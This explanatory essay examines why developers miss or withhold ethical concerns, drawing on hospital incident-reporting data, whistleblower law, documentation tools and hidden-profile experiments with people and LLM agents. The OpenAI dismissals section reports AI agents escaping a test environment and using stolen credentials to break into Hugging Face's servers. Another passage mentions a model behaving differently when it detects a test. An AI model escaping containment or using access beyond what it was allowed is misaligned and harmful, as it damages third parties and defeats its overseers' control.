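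The older study is HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers flagged 420 suspicious cases in the records of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and physicians found 302 harm events among those cases. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of the events, and their incident reporting systems had captured 40 of the 293. The count covered some specialised systems, such as infection logs, but not every method a hospital might use to find harm.

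The 2025 count also included reviews of medical records and automatic monitoring of patients. Record reviews accounted for 54% of the 94 captured events and monitoring for 40%. A hospital can therefore improve its score a great deal without more staff speaking up. The change from 86% to 49% is weak evidence about whether nurses and doctors had become better at recognising harm or more willing to report it.

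The 2012 study is the better guide to channels that rely on the reporter. All 189 hospitals that responded had an incident reporting system. Administrators at the 34 hospitals where somebody had reported one of the events told the inspector general that staff had broad instructions to report all patient safety problems, but none of these hospitals kept a list of what to report. Such instructions closely resemble a request to report "anything with ethical implications".

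Administrators thought staff had not perceived 62% of all the events as reportable, nearly three-quarters of those that went unreported. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% of events were of a kind staff commonly reported but this time had not, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had also reported these 25%, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%, leaving most of the harm unreported.

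These were the administrators' guesses about their staff, so they have the same weakness as the later survey. A comparison within the study is more persuasive. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. They worked under the same kind of managers in both cases, and a nurse has at least as much reason to fear blame for a fall as for an infection. But hospitals often trained staff to report falls, and a fall is easy to recognize as an accident. The comparison suggests that recognition made a large difference, though it doesn't rule out fear, because falls are also harder to hide and the numbers are small.

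### What counts as harm?

Some doctors would say the staff were right not to report many of these events. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects to counting known complications as harm. In one case, a patient with a feeding tube breathed in some of its contents and developed pneumonia. The tube was standard care, and patients sometimes develop this kind of pneumonia even when staff do everything correctly. The inspector general's reviewers thought better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events.

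If the critic is right, the 46% partly reflects a disagreement about definitions. A nurse who calls pneumonia a known complication hasn't overlooked it, but a hospital that never records known complications can't find out whether it has twice as many as a nearby hospital. According to the HHS inspector general's *Adverse Events Toolkit*, clinical staff often fail to acknowledge harm because it is so routine.

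The nurse in this example already knows both what happened and to whom, yet the event goes unreported. This resembles Gogoll's interpretive deficit, in which a person has the facts but lacks a category that makes them stand out. Agreeing on what counts as harm would probably help more than giving such a nurse more information about the patient.

A precise rule helps only if people apply it correctly. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, and they reported five of those. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but it developed more than three days later. The inspector general recommended a list of potentially reportable events in 2012. In 2025, it recommended common definitions and a classification of harm, and its website still lists that recommendation as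 unimplemented.

Hospitals are only an analogy for software companies. A nurse may see the patient become ill, but the developer of a cache may never meet a user. Hospital reports also mostly concern harm that has already happened, while a company would want to hear about the cache before it hurts anyone. These differences suggest that recognition is harder in software, but the hospital figures don't show how much harder. Software companies also have no equivalent of the medical record, where an inspector could look for unreported harm.

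### Fear, futility and incentives

In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), Mark Graban interprets the hospital results differently. He uses researcher Ethan Burris's distinction between staying silent out of fear and staying silent because speaking up changes nothing, and he thinks the results point mostly to the second reason. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of the captured events to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvement.

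A nurse who sees two out of three reports lead to no action could reasonably believe that reporting is futile, and may well stop filing reports. The figures don't show that this belief kept staff from reporting, though. The hospitals did not give it as a reason, and not counting an event as harm is different from expecting that nobody would act on a report.

Someone who has noticed nothing has nothing to report, so neither fear nor a sense of futility explains their silence. This is part of why Gogoll sets principal-agent theory aside. He also objects that much knowledge is hard to put into words, but knowledge about the cache isn't.

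Gogoll does not consider one defence of the theory, which is that incentives affect what people bother to find out as well as what they reveal. A developer whose promotion depends on shipping features has little reason to spend an afternoon reading the company's privacy promises. A manager may prefer not to ask about deleted data, because an awkward answer would delay the launch. Both are genuinely ignorant, but better incentives might lead them to find out.

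An interview in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the research behind the Stanford brief mentioned earlier, shows how hard it is to separate the two. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, which he attributed to the company being "well-managed". Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may not have known about the problems, or he may have had good reasons not to look for them or discuss them with a researcher.

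Most of the 25 people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had worked on AI ethics, and they usually had no difficulty recognising ethical problems. But anyone who delayed a launch or missed a numerical target put their own career at risk. One interviewee said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another had started his former company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the person who found a serious problem just before a launch, and he realised that "there were really no protections in place for me".

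Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. They pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff relied on to get a hearing. One intern had three different bosses in three months.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Four participants refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the most frightened people, although staff with a grievance may also have been keener to talk. Its main limitation here is that the participants' job was to look for ethical problems. Their experience is good evidence of what can happen to someone who speaks up, but weak evidence about a developer who sees only a fast cache and no ethical problem.

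*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) drew more on ordinary developers, surveying 115 people and interviewing 21. Participants' own ethical concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their livelihoods or because their companies rewarded other things. The researchers concluded that engineers need the power, including collective power, to act on problems as well as help identifying them.

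This seriously challenges any account that blames ignorance alone. But it does not show that ignorance is rare, because people in a study can only report the concerns they have. An engineer could have strong views about military contracts and still not realise that a routine setting breaks a promise to users.

### How a concern loses force

When a developer does speak up, little may come of it, even if nobody is hostile. Gogoll attributes this loss of credibility to organisations assigning credibility by role, so that colleagues believe a developer about code, a lawyer about regulations and a product manager about users. This is broadly sensible, because nobody has time to check every claim from scratch, but it works badly for a claim that combines two of these subjects.

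Suppose the developer of the cache learns that some of the app's users are trying to hide from abusive former partners. The developer tells a manager that a deleted profile stays visible for three days and that somebody could use it to find its owner. Gogoll's four forms of attenuation might then look like this:

- Reframing: the manager opens a ticket called "Reduce cache lifetime", which joins a long list of performance improvements. The ticket does not mention the danger.
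- Deferral: the manager forwards "a question about data retention" to the legal department. A lawyer checks the official retention period, finds it lawful and closes the matter.
- Dismissal as overreach: the manager replies that the product team decides what users need and that the developer should concentrate on the cache.
- Silencing: the next time the developer finds a problem, they keep it to themselves because they expect the same response or a worse one.

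In the first two cases, the manager helps by ordinary standards. But the ticket and the legal question each cover only half of the concern, which weakens it. Gogoll explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Paul Faulkner. A company may rely on its developers to produce working code without trusting them as people whose views on its ethics deserve an answer.

Reframing an ethical concern is not always harmful. Ethics staff often do it themselves, presenting the concern as a matter of product quality. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. A ticket to reduce the cache's lifetime would protect the users if somebody completed it that week. Reframing does harm when it gives the problem a lower priority than the original description would have.

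Companies are sometimes justified in discounting a developer's concern, since the developer can be wrong about the law or about what users want. Gogoll does not measure how often companies discount a concern that turns out to be correct, and doing so would be difficult.

Gogoll's account of silencing includes an incentive problem, even though he sets principal-agent theory aside. He cites Morrison and Milliken's work on organisational silence, in which employees withhold information because they expect speaking up to be ineffective, risky or unwelcome, and he calls silence a rational adaptation to repeated dismissal. A developer who knows something and keeps quiet because of the likely consequences is the kind of employee that principal-agent theory describes.

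### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved people who had plainly recognised a problem. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

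On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company gave no details but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that communications about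 the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety.

The public record does not settle whose account is right. If the researchers are right, other staff have good reason to be afraid. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague may still hesitate to raise a concern, because it isn't clear from the outside what the three did wrong. Explaining the rule more specifically might reassure people who don't intend to break it, although the company may have legal or privacy reasons not to do so.

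The case is about people's willingness to report problems, not their ability to recognize them, since finding and discussing safety problems was part of the researchers' work. It does not show that reporting at OpenAI has fallen. The letter expressed a fear about the company's culture, and nobody has published figures on concerns raised before and after the dismissals.

### Whom California's law protects

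California has a law aimed at fear of this kind, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). It applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It calls whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency", a phrase that also appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom had requested.

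*California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate. Companies must tell all employees about these rights, which could give the impression that the law protects everyone who works there.

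The protection in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It applies to "covered employees", whose responsibilities include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

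Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report such matters anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must update the employee monthly on the investigation, which is a sensible way to address the belief that reporting is pointless as well as the fear of doing it.

Ordinary developers will rarely qualify. Most work for companies that do not train advanced AI models. Even at a company that does, an engineer who maintains a cache or a billing system probably isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The harms are also too small. A profile that persists for three days after being deleted falls far below the threshold for catastrophe, and the skewed training data and the rounding rule among Gogoll's examples would normally fall below it too.

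Safety researchers are much more likely to be covered, but the list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Chan does not mention SB 53 in connection with the OpenAI dismissals, and other laws might be relevant to them.

California's older whistleblower law is broader. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a violation of the law. A developer who realised that the cache broke a privacy law might be able to rely on this. But protection under both laws depends on what the reporter believes, so it helps only after someone has recognised a possible problem. A developer who has never heard of the promise or the privacy law would have no reason to think the cache broke either.

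Companies could look for unexpected problems without waiting for a whistleblower, but few promise to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because the policies concentrated on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only what companies had put in writing, and some may do more in practice. But a company with no other way to find an unlisted problem relies heavily on an employee happening to mention it.

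### Asking an outsider whether to worry

Someone who is unsure whether an observation matters may not want to make a formal report. OAISIS, a non-profit later renamed the AI Whistleblower Initiative, set up a service called Third Opinion for people in this position at AI companies. An employee submits a question anonymously and without confidential information. The organisation helps word it, finds suitable independent experts and passes back their answers. The employee can then decide whether to take the matter further.

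The service helps people who are unsure as well as people who are afraid, because they need only a suspicion to use it. For example, an engineer could ask whether it is normal for a model to behave differently when it appears to detect a test. An expert on the subject may know at once whether this is worrying.

It would help less with the 72-hour cache. An outside expert could say that privacy laws often restrict how long a company keeps deleted data, but would not know what this company had promised its customers. The engineer may be unable to explain the system properly without revealing confidential details, and after the dismissals at OpenAI, staff may be especially nervous about what they are allowed to disclose. Above all, the engineer has to find the cache odd enough to ask about. A confidential adviser inside the company, such as a privacy lawyer who answers informal questions, could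 check what customers were promised, but some employees would trust an insider less.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which changes would lead people to report more:

| What the company adds | Who should then report more |
|---|---|
| Protection from punishment | Developers who see a problem but are afraid |
| A reply to every report, saying what happened | Developers who think reporting is pointless |
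| Time and credit for reporting | Developers who are rewarded only for other work |
| Facts about users, promises and laws | Developers who did not see a problem |

A company could introduce these changes in randomly chosen teams and compare the results. If fear is the main cause of silence, protection should increase useful reports much more than extra facts do. If ignorance is the main cause, the opposite should happen.

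If reports increase after one change, the other explanation could still be right. Suppose 100 developers know of a detail like the cache, 20 recognise it as a problem, and half of those are willing to report it. The company receives ten reports. Protection that made everyone willing would raise this to 20, while a briefing that raised the number who recognise the problem from 20 to 80 would raise it to 40. Both remedies work, so the company has to compare how much each one increases reporting.

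It should also count different kinds of report separately. Protection should mainly bring in problems that a developer can recognise from the code, such as passwords in a log, while a briefing about customers should bring in more problems like the cache. The total alone could mislead, since a company that invites more reports may receive many harmless ones, as curl did.

In practice, the changes are hard to separate. A notice about legal protection usually describes what people may report, which gives them some context, and a manager who spends an hour explaining the privacy promises also signals that it is safe to discuss them. The experiment would work better if the notice contained no examples and the briefing did not mention reporting.

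A cheaper test is to have an outsider survey developers in confidence about anything they have seen that worries them, and then have someone who knows the products examine a sample of the code. If the survey reveals concerns that never reached the official channel, people are holding back. If the examiner finds problems that developers did not mention even in the survey, despite knowing the details, the developers probably did not recognise them as problems. The hospital studies included an independent examination but no confidential survey of staff, so their results can't distinguish a nurse who saw no harm from one who saw it but thought it wiser not to say so.

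A company that suspects both causes has to be careful with anonymity, which protects frightened staff but can also prevent the conversation needed to establish whether a detail matters. A lawyer who receives an unsigned note saying "the profile cache keeps data for 72 hours" may need to ask which data it keeps, whose data it is, and whether deletion clears it. A channel that lets the lawyer send questions back without learning the reporter's name would avoid most of this problem, if the reporter returns to read them.

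## Arrangements that bring context and detail together

A company could find out about the 72-hour cache by telling its developers about the deletion promise before asking them to report anything, or by letting the lawyer who knows about the promise question them about stored data.

Companies probably need to brief developers on legal commitments and also have lawyers ask developers how data is stored. Nobody can brief a developer on every contract and law, and a lawyer won't ask about a kind of storage they have never heard of. But a developer who knows roughly what the company has promised can mention a copy of the data that the lawyer missed, and the lawyer can then ask about such copies next time.

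### Gogoll's translation layer

Gogoll calls his remedy a translation layer. He means a regular practice that changes how people understand and receive each other's knowledge, which a new channel for messages would not do. Four of his principles describe its work, and the cache shows what each might mean in practice:

- **Two-way flow:** the lawyer explains the deletion promise to the developers, and the developers explain to the lawyer where the product keeps copies of data.
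- **New categories:** developers learn to treat the lifetime of a cache as a matter of users' privacy as well as speed. Gogoll thinks a briefing alone won't achieve this, since his insurance engineer already knew about the correlation with race.
- **Trust in developers' ethical testimony:** managers have to hear what the developers think about the effect on users before they decide. Gogoll wants such testimony to be "a required input rather than an optional contribution".
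- **Targeted inquiry:** someone asks detailed questions at points already identified as risky, such as any change to how the product deletes data.

His fifth principle is that a company should do all of this together, although his figures imply that one improvement alone would also narrow the gap.

Gogoll links the layer to three phases of work from his book with Zuber. In the identification phase, developers and people who know the setting look for ethical questions together. In the second, they deliberate without the usual ranking of whose word counts on which subject. In the implementation phase, the team turns its conclusions into technical specifications, tests and limits on what the software may do.

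This last phase may be the most useful for the cache. The team could write an automatic test that deletes an invented user and then searches every data store for anything left behind. A developer who joined a year later and added another cache would learn about the promise when the test failed, provided the test also searched new stores.

A two-way flow of information might reveal opportunities as well as harms. Gogoll imagines a product manager who knows that many people on a jobs website care for children or relatives but doesn't know how the site ranks applicants. The manager therefore can't see that the ranking penalises career gaps, or suggest that the site present those gaps to employers as caregiving experience. A form that covers only risks would probably miss that suggestion.

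The translation layer is so far a list of functions, and Gogoll reports no test of it. He goes too far in arguing that his theory rules out a universal blueprint because knowledge is spread differently in each company and nobody could know enough to design one procedure for all. Hospitals in very different countries used the same surgical checklist, and their staff supplied the local facts. Without a concrete version, the idea is also hard to test. If a company tried it and nothing improved, a defender could always reply that the company had neglected one of the functions.

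### Agile teams and the product owner

The way many software teams work already has some of the features Gogoll wants. Under agile methods such as Scrum, a team builds software in short cycles called sprints. It demonstrates the result at a sprint review and discusses how the work went at a retrospective. A product owner represents the customers and decides what the team should build next.

Gogoll thinks the flat structure of these teams helps, because developers who are free to question a plan are more likely to be heard. He also sees promise in "Sprint 0", a preparatory period when the team can learn what matters in a field such as medicine before it writes any code.

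Gogoll considers agile methods only a partial remedy. Retrospectives give developers time to reflect, but a team that thinks of a cache purely as a way to save time will reflect on how much time it saved. The product owner knows the customers but not most of the code, so a company that relies on this one person to connect the two has a single point of failure. Short sprints also keep everyone's attention on what they can ship next. Gogoll therefore wants teams to return periodically to the questions of Sprint 0, which he calls "ethical interrupts".

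These are predictions from his theory, and he does not compare agile teams with others. The product owner might deal with part of the problem by asking at every sprint review, "What data did we start keeping, dropping or sharing in this sprint?" A developer could then mention the cache without thinking of it as an ethical matter. The product owner would still have to know about the deletion promise, or know whom to ask.

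### A document that accompanies the data

Researchers have tested some small parts of the remedy. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied datasheets, which explain how a dataset was collected, what it contains and which uses to avoid.

Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a project for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Every engineer received this description and 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud as they worked, for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

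| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the work | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineers with a datasheet tended to notice problems sooner, but the groups were small. If datasheets had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one such experiment in five.

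The stronger evidence is what the engineers were reading when they noticed problems. Four of them raised their first ethical problem with the datasheet open. Another joked that confidentiality was somebody else's concern, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The datasheet prompted someone to notice a problem six times in all, three of them after technical passages, such as the one on how the photographs were selected. The engineers already knew what the shops wanted, so a plain fact about the data could be enough to show them a problem.

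The datasheet also made the task easier than it would be at work, because it included warnings that the photographs showed mostly white men and that the people in them might not have consented. In a company, somebody would have to notice these things before writing them down. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

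The direct question had a larger effect than the datasheet. By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet and 10 of the 11 with one had named at least one problem. Most could recognise an ethical issue but needed to be asked. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people may get into the habit of answering "no" to a question that appears on every form.

Better information can start a debate about a problem but won't settle it. Even after recognising a problem, the engineers reached different conclusions. One worried that a false match could put an innocent person's life at risk. Another thought the shops should accept more false alarms, because missing a thief would cost them more.

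Datasheets also depend on someone writing them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports that 14 practitioners interviewed at a large technology company documented data in largely improvised and short-sighted ways.

### Showing possible harms while people work

A tool can also alert people to possible harms without a colleague having to write a document first. *Farsight* (2024) describes one for people who build AI products by writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model. The tool compares each prompt with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and displays a warning symbol if the prompt resembles many of them. Clicking the symbol shows related reports and AI-generated suggestions of who might use the product and how it could hurt someone. For software that detects toxic comments, one suggestion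 was that HR departments might use it to screen job applicants.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers. Each person first listed possible harms from an AI email summariser without help. They then practised on a toxicity detector with one of three aids, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people practised with the full version of Farsight, which let them build and edit a diagram of uses, people affected and harms. Another 14 used a simpler version without the diagram. The remaining 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 kinds of harm.

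People listed an average of 2.42 more harms after the full version than they had at the start, and 3.00 more after the simpler version. Those who used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. Before the practice session, most participants began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with the people who would use the product. One described their earlier approach as "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective". This change is close to what Gogoll means by new categories, and participants applied the new way of thinking to a different product.

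The written guide also led some people to think more about users, so the number of harms may understate its value. But a longer list isn't necessarily more useful. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid people had used. Average scores did not change significantly with any of the aids. However, the raters barely agreed, so their scores are a poor guide to whether the extra harms were worth knowing about. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

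The final task came soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. The researchers had also asked everyone to look for harms, which perhaps few people do at work. One participant said, "I have never envisioned harm before."

*Privy* (2025) tested whether a similar idea improved the finished document. Twenty-four practitioners wrote privacy impact assessments for AI product ideas, 12 with a version of the paper's tool that used a language model and 12 with a template. Privacy experts judged the assessments written with the language model to be better. One participant found the tool's questions helpful "when you don't have a line of thought to grasp on to".

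Both tools mainly provide context. They can suggest that a deleted profile might put someone in danger, but they can't flag a cache that isn't described in their input, and a product that is still an idea has no cache yet. A team would have to use the tool again after writing the code and give it access to what they had built.

### Why a meeting may not be enough

Gogoll considers bringing the developer and the lawyer together necessary but not sufficient for combining the two kinds of knowledge. He discusses value-sensitive design, a method in which designers identify values such as fairness, consult the people affected and translate those values into technical requirements. A workshop of this kind can establish that fairness matters in insurance pricing, but the geocoding step will come up only if a data engineer thinks to mention it.

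Psychologists have studied a similar failure since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task now called a hidden profile. In their experiment, groups of four students discussed three imaginary candidates for student president. Each student had read only some of the facts, and those facts made the best candidate look worse than a rival. The members of each group together had enough information to correct this, but the groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion.

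A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. The best candidate has eight strengths and a rival has four. Each of the four students knows all of the rival's strengths but only two of the best candidate's, and each knows a different two. Everyone therefore arrives preferring the rival by four strengths to two.

Shared facts are also more likely to come up by chance. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time. At a launch meeting, everyone knows the release date and perhaps one person knows about the cache, so the release date is more likely to be mentioned.

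*Consilience* (2026), a paper on reasoning by groups of AI agents, cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile experiments. Groups spent much more of their discussion on shared information than on facts that only one member held. They were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

A launch meeting could go worse than these experiments, because the developer may not see that the cache matters to the discussion, whereas a student who knows that a candidate is honest can see that this matters to the choice. But colleagues have an advantage, because they know that a lawyer and a developer have different information and can ask each other about it. Participants in a hidden-profile task usually don't know which of their facts the others lack.

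### The same task for AI agents

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave hidden-profile tasks to groups of AI agents. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to one of the possible towns. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. As with the cache and the deletion promise, the two facts rule out the bridge only when combined.

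Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents found the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Groups of people also tried three of the tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the same three tasks, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3% after 20. Telling them to share all their information raised this to 46.7%. On a set of 18 tasks, changing the procedure made a much larger difference:

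| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two facts each and object to the favourite before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts well once they had them, so the main difficulty was getting each agent to share the facts that only it had.

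Revealing everything works in this test because the evacuation task has only 11 facts, whereas a developer may know thousands. The procedure in the third row is more practical, since each participant contributes only a fact or two and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. An agent can choose sensibly from a handful of facts, but a developer would still have to work out which of thousands to mention. A company could make the choice easier by giving the meeting a narrow subject, such as what happens to a user's data after a deletion request.

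Appointing someone to disagree is less reliable. When one agent in four took an adversarial role, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini agents had been sharing information well, and the dissenter disrupted this.

These percentages don't indicate how often real meetings fail, because the shared facts in the tasks were deliberately chosen to point to the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 also generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents could usually solve with all the facts and seldom without them. The models tested are well behind today's best, which may share information better. The researchers tried the improved procedure only on AI models, but it's a reasonable guess that it would help human teams too, since people and agents failed in similar ways.

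### Can AI read everything instead?

The difference between 30.1% and 80.7% suggests that a company could skip the meeting and give all the facts to one AI system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a broader argument of this kind. In their model, a headquarters oversees N local managers but has time to process information about only K of them. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone can achieve a share α of the uncoordinated value. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more value when

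λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

With ten managers, α = 0.5 and a headquarters that can process information about only two of them, the model guarantees that centralisation is worthwhile only if coordination multiplies the value of the managers' effort by more than about 8.1. If AI lets headquarters process information about all ten, this threshold falls to about 1.6. Centralisation can still be worthwhile below these thresholds.

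The model is about efficient production and assumes that headquarters can recognise useful information once it has the capacity to process it. AI helps with some obstacles to ethically relevant knowledge more than others.

AI helps most when there is too much material for a person to read. No manager could read the storage project's 5 million lines of code, which would fill about 100,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that models could consider up to a couple of thousand pages at once. A model with that capacity would have to read the code in at least 50 parts or search it for specific things. If different agents read different parts, one may find the cache and another the deletion routine, which creates a new hidden profile among the agents. Larger models reduce this problem.

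An AI system that reads everything can still produce too many warnings. In the earlier example, it would have to check 500,000 pairings of a detail with a contextual fact. If ten of them mattered and it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, people would receive about 5,000 false alarms. A second automated check could remove many of these, but it might also remove some warnings about real problems.

AI can help with unwritten knowledge where people have left traces of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that learn workers' know-how from transcripts and even records of their eye movements. A developer who has never documented the cache may have complained in a chat that deleted profiles "hang around for days", and an AI system could find that message and check it against the code. But a nurse's sense of which patients are too embarrassed to correct their records may leave no trace. An AI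 system could interview the nurse, though it would need some idea of what to ask. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices and in dealing with rare situations, but expect this advantage to shrink.

Judging relevance still requires context, but much of that context is also written down. If the company gives an AI system the customer contract and the privacy policy as well as the code, the system could find a connection between them that no employee has made. This seriously challenges Gogoll's argument, because the system would not depend on a developer recognising the issue first. It could still miss a promise that a salesperson made over the phone, and somebody would have to decide what to do about a practice that is lawful but unfair.

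Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that privacy laws and limits on data use can prevent companies from pooling all this information. A system that reads every employee's messages is also a form of surveillance, and staff who know about it may put less in writing, which would leave the system with less of the information it relies on.

Centralisation may also give people less reason to learn. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers have less incentive to invest in local knowledge if they have no alternative to working with headquarters. Developers who expect a central system to catch every ethical problem may likewise stop asking who uses their product.

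AI can also bring context to the developer, as Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would suggest. A coding assistant with access to the company's contracts could point out the deletion promise when the developer sets the cache's lifetime. It would not have to read anyone's messages, and the developer could fix the problem before there was anything to report.
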